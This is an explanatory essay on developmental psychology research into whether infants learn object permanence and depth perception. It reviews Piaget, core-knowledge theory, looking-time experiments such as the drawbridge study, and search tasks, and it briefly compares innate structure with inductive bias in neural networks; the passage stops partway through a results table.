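# Do infants learn object permanence and depth perception from experience, and what does the answer mean for comparing AI with children?

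## The two abilities and the rival accounts of their origin

Object permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist, in a definite place, while it is out of sight. A toddler relies on this when she watches a ball roll under the sofa and gets down to look for it there. Depth perception is the ability to see how far away surfaces are and which of two is nearer. Someone pouring tea uses it to bring the spout over the cup rather than in front of it. Adults use both abilities without effort. Philosophers have long asked whether babies have to learn them, and since the 1930s psychologists have tried to answer the question by observation and experiment.

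People often use the two abilities together, since an object can be hidden only by something nearer to the viewer. But depth perception is seeing how far away visible things are, while object permanence is understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight, so infants might learn one from experience and not the other.

Depth perception involves several abilities. The image in each eye is flat, so the brain has to work out distance from three kinds of cues. Motion cues arise when the observer or an object moves. Near things sweep across the view faster than far ones, and a moving object covers and uncovers the background behind it. The main binocular cue is disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images, which the brain uses to judge relative depth (stereopsis). Pictorial cues are those a painter can use on a flat canvas, such as perspective, shading, relative size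 and overlap. According to Johnson (2026), in *Infant Perception*, infants become sensitive to motion cues at roughly two months, binocular cues at roughly four and pictorial cues at roughly seven, so whether depth perception is learned could depend on the type of cue.

### Piaget: objects built through action

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget gave the first detailed theory of how children come to know about objects, based largely on games he played with his own children. He described a permanent object as one that "continues to exist outside of the perceptual field" (quoted in New Learning Online's *Piaget's Stages of Child Development*). He thought that young babies have no notion of such objects. *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (Piaget, 1955) compares the young infant to "a solipsist who is unaware of himself as subject", someone who knows only his own actions and does not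 know that they are his.

In Piaget's account, babies come to understand objects by acting on them. A baby starts with a few repeatable action patterns, or schemas, such as sucking, looking and grasping. Assimilation is using a thing as material for a schema the baby already has, as when it sucks whatever touches its lips. Accommodation is adjusting the schema to the thing. At first the baby hardly separates the two, and a thing is little more to it than something to suck or look at. As the baby gains more schemas and connects them, so that it grasps what it sees and looks at what it grasps, it begins to treat things as separate from any one action on them. Eventually the child understands itself as one object among others in a stable space.

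Piaget divided this sensorimotor period, from birth to about two years, into six stages. The ages below come from *Infancy* (Ginsburg and Opper, 2016), and the descriptions of behaviour come from *Object Concept* (Johnson, 2020).

| Stage | Age | What the infant does when something vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Birth to 1 month | Seeks the breast again after losing contact |
| 2 | 1 to 4 months | Keeps looking toward where a person left the room |
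| 3 | 4 to 10 months | Looks down for a dropped toy; retrieves a partly covered one |
| 4 | 10 to 12 months | Uncovers a fully hidden toy, but may search at an old hiding place |
| 5 | 12 to 18 months | Follows several visible moves and searches at the last place |
| 6 | 18 months to 2 years | Allows for moves made out of sight and searches all the possible places |

The age boundaries are approximate. Johnson puts the start of active search for hidden objects at about 8 months, while Spelke (1998), in *Nativism, Empiricism, and the Origins of Knowledge*, puts it at about 9.

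Piaget thought that an infant who lifts a cloth to find a hidden object still lacks full object permanence. When someone asked one of his daughters, aged 15 months, where papa was, she pointed to his office window, even though she could see him in the garden. Piaget took such mistakes as a sign that the child still ties an object to the place where she usually finds it. He thought that infants learn about distance through action too, as when a baby who is learning to reach, at four to six months, finds out which things are within reach.

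Looking experiments suggest that infants keep track of partly or fully hidden objects over short delays from about two to four months, before they can handle objects. The best known of these experiments shows babies a screen that seems to swing through a hidden box. These results count against the idea that infants learn object permanence by handling things. But Johnson (2010), in *How Infants Learn About the Visual World*, points out that a brief memory of a hidden object falls well short of Piaget's criterion, which was accurate search across several hiding places. Some of the disagreement over when object permanence begins is therefore about how much an infant must do to demonstrate it.

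### Other accounts

The Gestalt psychologists Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler held that the brain organises what it sees into the simplest and most cohesive pattern from the start, so that even a newborn sees whole things. Young infants do not seem to see this way. Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, concluded that babies pick out objects by how surfaces are arranged in depth and how they move, with no general preference for good form. *Gestalt relations and object perception*, a developmental study, adds that two-year-olds group a scene into simple, uniform units, but that research had not found this tendency at three or four months.

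James and Eleanor Gibson rejected the usual view, dating from Bishop Berkeley in the 1700s, that the senses deliver meagre, ambiguous data which the mind must learn to interpret. They argued that the light reaching a moving observer already has structure that specifies the surfaces it came from. For instance, when one object passes behind another, the nearer edge gradually hides its visible texture, a pattern that occurs when something is being covered. On this view, as Adolph and Kretch put it in *Learning to Perceive or Perceiving to Learn?*, animals perceive in order to learn and need not learn to perceive. They learn how to find useful information and what it allows them to do, and each new skill, such as crawling, gives them access to more of it. Eleanor Gibson, who with Richard Walk devised the "visual cliff" test of whether babies avoid a drop, rejected the choice between nature and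 nurture.

Nativist accounts attribute a capacity mainly to unlearned, specialised structure, and the leading one is Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, proposes six early-emerging systems, each with its own subject matter. They are intermediate between perception and explicit belief, and they keep working throughout life. The philosopher Mark Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, lists their subjects as objects, places, number, forms, agents and social beings. The object system picks out bodies that hold together, move separately from one another and tend to keep their size and shape as they move, but it does not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe.

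One argument for such a system is that children never get to see an object go out of existence, so they have no contrasting case from which to learn that objects persist. Johnson replies that infants don't have to learn by contrast and could also learn by linking successive views of an object that goes out of sight and returns. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) object in *How do babies come to know what babies know?* that calling core knowledge a product of evolution doesn't explain how it develops in an individual baby. They seem right that this explanation is missing, but its absence is not evidence that babies acquire the knowledge by learning.

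Infants readily pick up regularities, which lends some support to accounts that emphasize learning. *Statistical Learning Across Development* describes an experiment in which Kirkham and colleagues showed babies of two, five and eight months a stream of six coloured shapes arranged in three fixed pairs. The first shape in a pair always predicted the second, but after each pair, any of three shapes was equally likely to come next. Once the babies had lost interest, they looked longer at the same shapes in random order, so they had registered the pairing. But learning which visible shape follows another is quite different from expecting a hidden one to be there. *Statistically defined visual chunks engage object-based attention* argues that this kind of learning helps to form infants' representations of objects, since babies rely at first on a few cues, chiefly motion, and add others with age.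 The paper leaves open how much is learned and how much is innate.

Modern constructivists keep Piaget's idea that the child assembles knowledge from simpler parts, but they don't think this depends entirely on handling objects. Chen and Westermann (2018), in *Different novelties revealed by infants’ pupillary responses*, familiarised infants with two pairings of a sight and a sound. The pupils of 15-month-olds widened at new combinations of the familiar parts, whereas those of 10-month-olds widened only at new parts. Johnson likewise thinks infants build up their perception of a partly hidden object by scanning its visible pieces and joining them together. Rational constructivists, a group around Alison Gopnik, describe the child as revising theories according to probability. Cain notes that they allow the child innate starting theories, so their view is somewhat less empiricist than it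 sounds.

### Four questions inside one

"Is it innate or learned?" runs together at least four questions, which can have different answers for the same ability:

- Is the ability present at birth?
- Does it need experience of that very kind? For depth perception, that means looking at scenes with depth in them; for object permanence, seeing things disappear and come back.
- Does it need any sensory input at all, counting the activity that the nervous system generates before birth?
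- Can experience alter it, by sharpening it, shifting it or letting it fade?

Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, calls a cognitive system innate if it is present and working at the infant's first effective encounters with information about the things it applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. An innate system in this sense need not be present at birth. Moore and Lewkowicz prefer to count any functional change that results from experience as learning. Spelke objects that a concussion from a bad fall would then count as learning. Her narrower definitions are more useful here because an experimenter can test them by controlling what an animal sees and then observing what it can do when it first encounters the things the system applies to.

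An ability that appears early may still have been learned. Three-month-olds cannot reach or crawl effectively, so whatever they know about objects cannot come from handling them or crawling, but they have been looking around for three months. Spelke concluded in 1998 that this knowledge came from either earlier visual experience or growth from within, and that studies of younger infants had not yet shown which. Infants can also learn quickly. Johnson reports that four-month-olds who first watched a fully visible ball make a few passes then anticipated its return from behind a screen about as often as six-month-olds do. The benefit faded within half an hour, so this is much weaker evidence that infants ordinarily acquire the ability this way than that they can.

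Absence at birth proves just as little in the other direction. A newborn's acuity is somewhere between 20/200 and 20/400 (a newborn sees at 20 feet what an adult sees at 200 to 400), so a baby may fail a test because the display is a blur. Or the relevant circuits may still be growing. That is maturation: babies are born without teeth and do not learn to have them. Infant rhesus monkeys, Johnson notes, anticipate a hidden object's return at five weeks about as well as human babies do at four months, and monkey vision in general matures roughly four times as fast. If hours of watching were all that mattered, the monkeys should not be so far ahead. (They might still be learning, since better eyes get more out of every hour.)

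Spelke proposed a stricter rule, that researchers should conclude a child has learned something only when different environments produce different knowledge. Nobody can vary a human baby's surroundings drastically enough to test this, which is why much of the argument relies on studies of animals and of people who gain their sight late. In 1998, she judged that depth perception and face processing had the strongest case for innate knowledge, and she did not include knowledge of hidden objects in that group.

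The question about sensory input of any kind has become harder to answer with a plain yes or no. Before the eyes receive patterned light, bursts of spontaneous activity called retinal waves sweep across the retina. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, asked whether activity like this could teach the visual cortex anything. They generated artificial patterns with a simple rule, under which a point becomes active once enough of its neighbours are, and gave the patterns to an algorithm that searches for an efficient code. The algorithm produced detectors for short, tilted edges, much like cells in the primary visual cortex and the detectors it produces from photographs of natural scenes. Albert and colleagues call this "innate learning". Behpour, Field and Albert (2021), in *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate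 Learning Pattern*, point out that this is efficient because one learning rule can serve both before and after the eyes open. These are simulations, and detecting edges is much simpler than perceiving depth, let alone representing hidden objects. But they raise the possibility that an ability could develop without any input from the outside world and still be the product of something very like learning.

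The clearest example of experience altering an ability comes from speech. In *Perceptual Narrowing During Infancy*, Maurer and Werker (2014) describe experiments in which English-learning babies of six to eight months could tell apart Hindi consonants that English-speaking adults find hard to distinguish. The babies had not needed to hear Hindi to do this, but without hearing it they lost the ability over the next few months. Experience can create an ability, speed up its development, improve it or merely maintain it, and only in the first case is the ability learned from nothing.

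### Learning from scratch

Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, observe that nativists and empiricists agree that a truly blank slate could not learn. Both believe in innate structure and in learning. Empiricists think that a small number of general-purpose learning systems account for nearly all learning. Nativists think there are also many special-purpose systems, some perhaps with concepts already in them.

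In machine learning the corresponding term is inductive bias, which means anything other than its data that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others. A convolutional network, a common design for processing images, has a good deal of inductive bias even when it is trained "from scratch". Its adjustable connections, or weights, start at random values, so before training it detects nothing useful. But its designers have arranged the weights in small filters, perhaps three pixels by three, and each filter slides over the whole image, applying the same nine weights everywhere. A layer that connected every input to every output would need 100 million weights to turn a 100-by-100-pixel image into a map of the same size. So even before training, the network is built to respond to local patterns and to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in the image.

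Learning from scratch means that the adjustable connections start without useful content, though the architecture and learning rule may be highly specialised. A baby could therefore learn about depth or hidden objects from scratch with a brain that evolved to do so. If retinal waves train the visual cortex before birth, however, a baby is not learning entirely from scratch when it first opens its eyes. How much built-in structure a learner needs also depends on the quality of its data. According to *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, nativists assume that a newborn's visual experience is too sparse and noisy to learn from without rich innate structure.

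How babies acquire object permanence and depth perception determines what a comparison between AI and children measures. If babies acquire them by general learning from a few months of experience, a network that needs far more data is a worse learner. But if evolution supplied much of the structure, the network also has to make up for lacking it.

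## Looking-time experiments on hidden objects

Babies do not search for fully hidden toys until they are about eight or nine months old, so researchers studying what younger infants expect need a measure that does not require reaching. They usually measure how long the infants look. Since the 1980s, much of the evidence that infants of two to six months keep track of hidden objects has come from observers who watch babies through peepholes and time their looks.

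Habituation is the decline in an infant's looking when an experimenter shows her the same display repeatedly. Her looking usually increases when a new display replaces it, and it increases more if the new display seems very different. Researchers can therefore compare her looking at two new displays to work out which one she treats as more like the old one. In the violation-of-expectation method, the experimenter stages one event that obeys some rule about objects and another that breaks it, and takes longer looking at the second as a sign that the infant expected the rule to hold. Many of these experiments also begin with habituation, which makes the results harder to interpret. A baby may look longer at an event because it is new to her, because she still likes something familiar in it, or because she expected something else to happen.

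### The drawbridge experiment

In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist T. G. R. Bower reported several signs that babies under six months know about hidden objects. For example, five-month-olds reached for an object after he had darkened the room. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, pointed out that these babies may only have been finishing a reach they had already begun. They wanted an experiment whose results couldn't be explained this way, so they used the principle that two solid things cannot be in the same place. If a baby is puzzled when a screen swings through the place where a box is hidden, she must have some idea that the box is still there.

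Each baby sat on a parent's lap facing a wooden screen hinged along one edge. The screen began flat on the floor, on the baby's side of the hinges. It swung up and away from her through 180 degrees until it lay flat on the far side, then swung back, like a drawbridge. There was no box yet. A trial ended when she looked away for two seconds, and the experimenters repeated the event until she looked no more than half as long over three trials in a row as she had over the first three. This took about seven trials.

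They then stood a yellow box behind the screen, gave the baby two short looks at it and alternated two test events, showing each one three times. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped at 120 degrees, where it met the box, and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen hid the box but kept turning through the full 180 degrees, and when it swung back, the box was standing where it had been. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical screen that had no box behind it. When the first screen touched the box, they switched the lighting so that the baby saw the second screen, reflected in the mirror, finish the swing. Adults who did not know the trick noticed only a flicker, which the babies had already seen during habituation.

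A baby who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the possible event, because the 120-degree swing was new and she had already watched the full swing until she lost interest. Instead, the 21 babies, whose average age was five months and twelve days, looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials. Such a difference would very rarely occur by chance (p = 0.0004).

The babies might simply have liked bigger swings. To check, the experimenters showed the same swings to 22 other babies with the box off to one side, where the screen could not hit it. These babies showed no overall preference (p = 0.42), though those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. The full swing therefore had some appeal of its own, but only briefly.

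Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that five-month-olds know that a hidden object still exists and where it is. They suggested that babies of this age fail to search because they cannot yet combine two actions, such as lifting a cloth and then grasping the toy. *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* later adapted the design for a neural network, replacing the screen with a falling plank.

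Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with younger babies. She replaced the mirror with a platform that lowered the box out of the way once the screen had hidden it. Her control groups saw the swings without a box. The table gives the average looking times in seconds. "Fast" babies met the habituation criterion in six or seven trials, and "slow" babies took longer or never met it.

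| Average age and group | Object behind the screen? | Full swing | Shorter swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months 14 days (12 babies) | Yes | 29.2 | 17.7 |
| 4 months 14 days (12 babies) | No | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3 months 24 days, fast (9 babies) | Yes | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3 months 24 days, slow (11 babies) | Yes | 23.5 | 27.7 |
| 3 months 24 days, fast (7 babies) | No | 17.1 | 19.8 |
| 3 months 24 days, slow (12 babies) | No | 20.3 | 18.3 |
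| 3 months 15 days, fast (12 babies) | Yes | 22.0 | 14.2 |
| 3 months 15 days, slow (12 babies) | Yes | 23.2 | 26.4 |

The older babies' result is clear. The younger ones showed no preference as a group, and Baillargeon divided them into fast and slow only after examining their looking times. Because dividing a sample this way can easily produce a false pattern, it matters that she found the same pattern when she applied the same rule to a new group (the last two rows), tested with a Mr. Potato Head toy in place of the box. The slow babies were also fussier during the test, perhaps because they had watched the habituation event for longer and were tired or bored. At most, then, some infants of three and a half months expect the screen to stop. The groups were small, and both the 1985 and the 1987 analyses pooled variation across trials instead of reducing each baby's looking times to a single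 difference, which can make a result look stronger than it is.

Baillargeon left open whether the expectation is innate. She wrote that infants might be born with it, or with a way of learning it from a few relevant observations. Babies wave their arms even before they can reach properly, and they could notice their hands covering things and disappearing behind them. The experiments ruled out only explanations that require skills a baby of three and a half months does not have, such as Piaget's coordinated actions.

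### Continuity and solidity

The drawbridge result depends on two expectations, that the box persists and that the screen cannot pass through it. Spelke combines these in her principle of continuity. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) defines continuity to mean that a moving object traces exactly one connected path through space and time, so it cannot vanish in one place and turn up in another. Two objects also can never occupy the same place at the same moment, which is the part of the principle called solidity.

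Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992, *Origins of knowledge*) showed four-month-olds an object falling behind a screen. They then removed the screen to show where the object had landed, and repeated this until the babies lost interest. Next they put a surface in the object's path. The object then turned up either on top of the surface, in a new position, or below it in the old position, which it could have reached only by passing through the surface. The babies looked longer when the object was below, compared with a control group that saw the same final scenes after physically possible events. Babies of two and a half months did much the same when a rolling object turned up on the far side of a barrier.

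These babies saw an object go behind a screen and later saw where it had ended up, but they never saw one thing pass through another. To find anything odd, they had to relate the object's final position to its earlier movement. In the drawbridge event, by contrast, the screen visibly keeps moving when it ought to stop.

The babies did not show every expectation that adults have. Four-month-olds looked no longer when a falling object turned up in mid-air than when it turned up on a surface. Six-month-olds likewise did not look longer when a rolling object stopped, for no apparent reason, just after it went out of sight. Spelke and colleagues found only weak signs, at eight and ten months, that infants expect a moving object to keep going smoothly. They compare this with adults, who often make mistakes about the path of a ball that leaves a curved tube but, in the published studies, never draw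 a path that has a gap or goes through a solid object. They think the expectations that appear first are the ones that remain central to how people think about objects. This unevenness is a problem for the idea that babies just absorb whatever regularities they see, since things fall in front of them all the time. It is less of a problem if babies find falling harder to follow, or see fewer clear examples of it, than one might suppose.

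Spelke, Simons and Wein (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, tested the "no gaps" part of the principle without staging anything impossible. They stood two narrow screens side by side with a space between them. Some four-month-olds saw a cylinder pass behind one screen, cross the space and pass behind the other. Others saw a cylinder go behind the first screen and, two seconds later, a cylinder emerge from behind the second, with nothing crossing the space. Adults who watch this second version conclude that there are two cylinders. The experimenters then removed the screens and showed either one cylinder or two. The babies who had seen the unbroken motion found two cylinders more novel, relative to the other groups, which fits the adult interpretation. Changing when an object reappeared from behind a single wide screen had no such effect.

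Eye movements gave a different result. In a 1978 experiment with a similar two-screen display, Moore, Borton and Darby found that the object's failure to appear between the screens disrupted tracking in nine-month-olds but not in five-month-olds. Spelke interprets this as a sign that infants have knowledge they cannot yet use to guide their actions. A skeptic could say that looking longer at a novel number of cylinders requires much less of a baby than expecting a particular object in a particular place.

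Baillargeon later proposed, in *Innate Ideas Revisited*, that continuity follows from a broader principle of persistence, as does cohesion, the idea that objects hold together. According to this principle, objects persist as they are in time and space, so a hidden object should not vanish, change size or fall apart. Nativists also point out that infants as young as two and a half months seem to find impossible outcomes odd in a range of events, including when an object goes behind something, into a container or under a cover. Babies that young have probably not seen enough of each kind of event to learn the outcomes one at a time, so a general principle seems more likely. This is a good argument against piecemeal learning, but it does not rule out that infants learn something general from watching ordinary objects go in and out of view.

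### Partly hidden objects

To adults, a dog standing behind a fence post looks like one dog. It is easier to test whether newborns see partly hidden objects this way than whether they remember a box that is out of sight, because part of the object stays in view.

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed four-month-olds a tilted rod sliding from side to side behind a block that covered its middle. After the babies habituated, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap where the block had been. Babies who had perceived a single rod behind the block should be surprised by the broken one. Compared with their last habituation trial, the babies looked 32.2 seconds longer at the broken rod and 0.6 seconds longer at the whole one. A comparison group that had watched only the top piece move looked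 about 8 seconds longer at each.

When the rod stood still behind the block, the result disappeared. The babies' looking rose by similar, small amounts for the whole rod and the broken one, even though the two visible ends had the same colour and lined up perfectly. This is a problem for the Gestalt view, which holds that good alignment should have been enough for them to see one rod. The babies also didn't seem to think that the rod stopped at the edges of the block. In a further experiment, after seeing the still rod behind the block, they looked longer at two rod pieces with a gap wider than the block than at a whole rod. Kellman and Spelke concluded that the babies saw the rod as continuing behind the block but had no definite impression of how, much as an adult has no definite impression of what is inside a closed box.

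Newborns respond differently even to the moving rod. Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) found that, after habituating to it, newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had previously seen two separate pieces. Johnson reports that two-month-olds had no preference in the standard version. When he and Richard Aslin made the block shorter or cut gaps in it, so that more of the rod was visible, two-month-olds responded as four-month-olds do. The same changes did not produce this response in newborns.

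This looks like steady development from nothing, and for a while it was one of the better arguments that infants must learn to see objects as whole. Newly hatched chicks do seem to see a partly hidden triangle as whole, but that is evidence from another species. Then Eloisa Valenza and colleagues (2006) found that newborns could see a partly hidden rod as whole under stroboscopic motion, in which the rod appears in a series of separate positions instead of gliding between them. If that result is right, babies need almost no visual experience to perceive a partly hidden object as whole in the simplest case, and some of the newborn failures come from difficulty in processing the motion. Johnson (2012) reports a suggestion that a very young visual system copes better with sparse displays than with rich ones. The later improvement is still large. In his 2026 review, Johnson puts the start of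 this ability at two months for moving objects with aligned edges, and at six or seven months for stationary objects. But none of these experiments varied what babies had seen beforehand, so they cannot separate the effects of visual experience from those of growth over the first two months.

### Teaching four-month-olds to anticipate

Johnson, Amso and Slemmer (2003) recorded babies' eye movements while a ball on a screen moved back and forth behind a box. If a baby keeps track of the hidden ball, her eyes should sometimes reach the far side of the box before the ball does. Six-month-olds anticipated the ball in this way in 43.6 per cent of their eye movements to it, and four-month-olds in 29.5 per cent. They then varied the babies' experience by letting other four-month-olds watch the ball move with no box in the way, though only for a couple of minutes. When the experimenters added the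 box, these babies anticipated the ball in 46.3 per cent of their eye movements to it, about the same as untrained six-month-olds.

The babies might only have learned to move their eyes from left to right. To test this, another group first watched a ball move up and down, then saw the usual sideways-moving ball go behind the box. They anticipated its reappearance in 49.7 per cent of cases.

Johnson and Shuwairi (2009), in *Learning and memory facilitate predictive tracking in 4-month-olds*, repeated the training and tested how long its effect lasts. The study included 60 babies, twelve in each of five groups. An eye movement counted as an anticipation if it began before the ball reappeared or within 150 milliseconds afterwards, which is too soon to be a reaction to the ball's return. The full preview was four trials of 30 seconds, during which the ball made 24 round trips.

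| What the babies saw before the test with the box | Anticipations |
|---|---|
| No preview | 26.6% |
| Two-minute preview | 39.9% |
| Two-minute preview, then a 30-minute wait | 24.5% |
| Two-minute preview, 30-minute wait, 30-second reminder | 32.6% |
| 30-second preview only | 22.7% |

Thirty seconds of visible motion had no effect by itself, but in the reminder group it restored much of the benefit for babies who had seen the full preview half an hour earlier, so they must have remembered something from that preview. The groups are small, though, and all these figures come from one laboratory's displays. Claes von Hofsten and colleagues, using real objects in three dimensions, found that untrained four-month-olds anticipated the object's reappearance in 47 to 50 per cent of cases. Johnson and Shuwairi suggest that the displays may explain some of the gap, along with von Hofsten's decision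 to count only trials on which the baby looked at the object both before and after it was hidden.

Science News' *Babies show eye for object lessons* presented the 2003 study as a challenge to the idea that babies are born knowing that hidden things persist. The same report gives the nativist reply that babies under six months may know that the ball is behind the box but lack the control to follow it systematically with their eyes. The training result is some evidence against this reply, since two minutes of watching a ball is unlikely to greatly improve a baby's control of her eyes. But it does not show that the preview gave the babies a new belief about objects, because the preview might instead have made the ball easier to keep in mind or more interesting to follow.

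The babies who had no preview got worse as the test went on, from anticipating on about 35 per cent of the ball's passes in the first trial to 28 per cent in the eighth, with a low of 16 per cent in between. If infants learn that hidden objects persist by watching them disappear and come back, these babies should have improved, because they saw exactly that dozens of times. (An experiment by Rosander and von Hofsten did find improvement over four cycles, in babies of about five months.) Seeing the whole path did help, but babies see plenty of whole paths in an ordinary day, so it is a little strange that an extra two minutes helped so much and that the benefit then faded.

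Anticipation is an imperfect measure. Bremner (2007) accepts that a baby could look ahead to the far side of the box without representing the ball while it is hidden. After a few repetitions, the baby may have learned only that interesting things appear there.

### Disputes over what longer looking means

The drawbridge experiment has attracted the most criticism, because the impossible event repeats the full swing from the habituation phase. Babies often prefer a familiar display until they have finished taking it in, and then prefer a new one. A baby still interested in the full swing would therefore look longer at the impossible event for reasons unrelated to the box.

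Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, habituated different babies to different drawbridge events, including the impossible one, and then showed them all the same set of tests. Looking time depended on how the test event compared with what the babies had already seen, and whether the event was impossible made no detectable difference. In a second experiment, babies given three familiarisation trials were more likely than those given seven to prefer the familiar swing. Cashon and Cohen (2000) also attributed eight-month-olds' looking times to novelty and familiarity. Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999), in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon*, left out the habituation phase. The babies looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, and the researchers concluded that babies simply prefer more motion.

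Baillargeon's control groups partly address this. The babies in her no-box groups went through the same habituation, so they too should have looked longer at the full swing if babies simply liked it for being familiar or bigger, but they didn't. The result from Rivera and colleagues is less damaging than it first seems, since babies who haven't already grown bored of the full swing might well prefer it. The Bogartz experiments are harder to dismiss because they kept the habituation phase and still found no sign that babies looked longer because an event was impossible. However, the groups in both Baillargeon's and Bogartz's experiments were small enough that either result could be a fluke. The drawbridge experiment is probably weak evidence by itself. The overall case for early object permanence is stronger, because Spelke's experiments with falling objects and pairs of screens also support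 it and have different weaknesses.

Marshall Haith made a more general objection in *Who Put the Cog in Infant Cognition?* (1998). Researchers had developed looking-time methods to test whether babies can tell two displays apart, but were now using them to credit babies with beliefs and reasoning, which he called rich interpretation. A baby who looks longer at the impossible event has noticed some difference, but she may have done so with a fading trace of the box, which is much less than knowing that the box exists. The objection has some merit, and it fits Johnson's point that a short-lived memory is not what Piaget meant by object permanence. But in the 1985 experiment, the box had been out of sight for about three seconds by the time the screen reached it, and the babies reacted to where the box was in relation to the moving screen. If a trace can last that long and support that reaction,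 it is already a simple representation of a hidden object in a definite place.

Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2014), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, offer the most developed alternative. They think that young infants perceive that an object persists, roughly as adults see a ball roll behind a sofa without reasoning about it, but only when the display provides many cues. Adults can tell that one thing is passing behind another from the Gibsons' cue alone, the gradual covering and uncovering of its surface at an edge, while four-month-olds need further cues, such as a visible edge on the covering surface together with a background that the surface also hides.

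The researchers habituated infants to a ball that rolled behind a box and out again. They then removed the box and showed the ball either moving along an unbroken path or vanishing and reappearing where the edges of the box had been. Six-month-olds looked longer at the broken path, so they had apparently seen the original motion as continuous. Four-month-olds looked longer at the unbroken path. When the box was only slightly wider than the ball, four-month-olds responded like six-month-olds, while two-month-olds showed no preference. At intermediate widths, the four-month-olds' preference shifted gradually from the broken path to the unbroken one as the box got wider.

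In *Conditions for Young Infants' Perception of Object Trajectories*, Bremner, Johnson and colleagues (2005) tested 140 four-month-olds to find out whether the time or the distance out of sight kept infants from seeing a ball's motion as continuous. Reducing either one was enough for the babies to see continuous motion. They saw it when a small ball sped up behind a wide box, which shortened the time, and when it slowed down behind a narrow one, which kept the distance short. They did not see the motion as continuous if the ball went in high and came out low, or if it went in falling and came out rising, even when there was a surface it could have bounced off.

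If a baby simply knew that objects persist, these limits would be surprising, because a box a few centimetres wider should not make her treat the ball as gone. Nativists can reply that she does know it but loses track of the ball when the display is too demanding, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that this would fit their data. They prefer the perceptual account because it is simpler. It may be simpler for rolling balls, but it also has to explain the drawbridge experiment. They suggest that babies perceive the hidden box as persisting and then see the screen pass through it, as they might with two visible objects. In 2014 this was a proposal for future experiments on stationary objects. The results with falling objects in Spelke's studies seem harder to explain this way because no collision ever appears, although a perceptual system that tracked both the object and the surface might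 account for them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In her 2023 restatement, Spelke describes core knowledge as something less than explicit belief, so her view does not require babies to reason as adults do. Bremner and colleagues do not deny that infants have some innate ability. The two sides still disagree about how much of the system is working before babies have seen objects go in and out of view.

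Spelke also claims that the core principles stay fixed throughout life. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* (2025) describes experiments in which adults and children aged four to six watched screen events that broke rules such as solidity and continuity, then predicted the outcomes of new events that were increasingly unlike those they had seen. Both groups set the rules aside after a small amount of this counterevidence. This suggests that experience can override these expectations more easily than the word "core" implies, though people who have grown up with cartoons may readily accept that things on a screen can pass through each other, and setting a rule aside during an experiment is different from never having had it.

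There is little evidence from newborns about fully hidden objects, which could settle whether infants learn object permanence from experience. The youngest babies in Spelke's experiments were two and a half months old. Bremner and colleagues point out that most claims about innate knowledge are based on studies of infants aged three or four months and older.

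## Search and reaching tasks

Babies of four or five months look at a swinging screen as if they knew there was a box behind it, but they don't lift a cloth to get a toy hidden under it until three or four months later. Piaget judged what infants know about hidden objects by whether they search for them, so anyone who accepts the looking results has to explain why searching starts so late. The explanations differ over whether babies' knowledge of hidden objects changes during those months or only their ability to use it. If only the ability changes, babies who learn to search are not learning anything new about objects.

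### Covers and darkness

Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) note in *Rethinking Infant Knowledge* that many researchers have confirmed Piaget's finding that babies retrieve a partly covered toy at a younger age than they search for a fully covered one. Babies also do better when darkness hides the toy than when a cover does. In a 1986 experiment, Bruce Hood and Peter Willatts showed five-month-olds an object on one side while holding their hands, then turned off the lights, took the object away and let go. The babies reached more often to the side where they had seen it. They could not start reaching until the room was dark, so they were not just finishing a movement begun in the light, as they might have been in Bower's earlier experiment.

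Shinskey and Munakata (2003) point out at least two possible explanations for this difference between darkness and covers. A baby in the dark can reach straight for the toy, but a cloth has to come off first, and she may not know how to remove it. Or her memory of the toy may be too weak to compete with the sight of a cloth where the toy used to be, whereas in the dark she sees nothing that conflicts with the memory.

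### Can babies manage the actions?

Means-end behaviour is acting on one thing to get another. In their means-end account, Baillargeon and colleagues suggest that five-month-olds know where the hidden toy is but cannot yet combine two actions to get it. Shinskey, Bogartz and Poirier (2000) describe a looking experiment that Baillargeon used to defend this view. Infants of five and a half months watched an experimenter retrieve a hidden object, and they looked longer when her actions could not have worked. Apparently, they could tell which actions would retrieve the object before they could carry out such actions themselves.

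Munakata and colleagues tested the account by teaching babies the action first. They put a toy out of reach on the far end of a towel and trained seven-month-olds to pull the towel. The training took nine minutes on average. Then they placed a transparent or opaque screen between the baby and the toy. The baby had to pull the towel in the same way with either screen. Half the trials had no toy, so the researchers could measure how often babies pulled the towel for its own sake.

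If babies lacked only the skill, the toy's presence should have made as much difference behind the opaque screen as behind the transparent one. The table shows how often the babies completed the action, which in the second and third experiments was pressing a button to make the toy slide down a ramp.

| Experiment (12 babies each) | Transparent, toy | Transparent, no toy | Opaque, toy | Opaque, no toy |
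|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towel | 73% | 33% | 46% | 36% |
| Button | 54% | 40% | 40% | 43% |
| Button, equal training with both screens | 67% | 41% | 51% | 50% |

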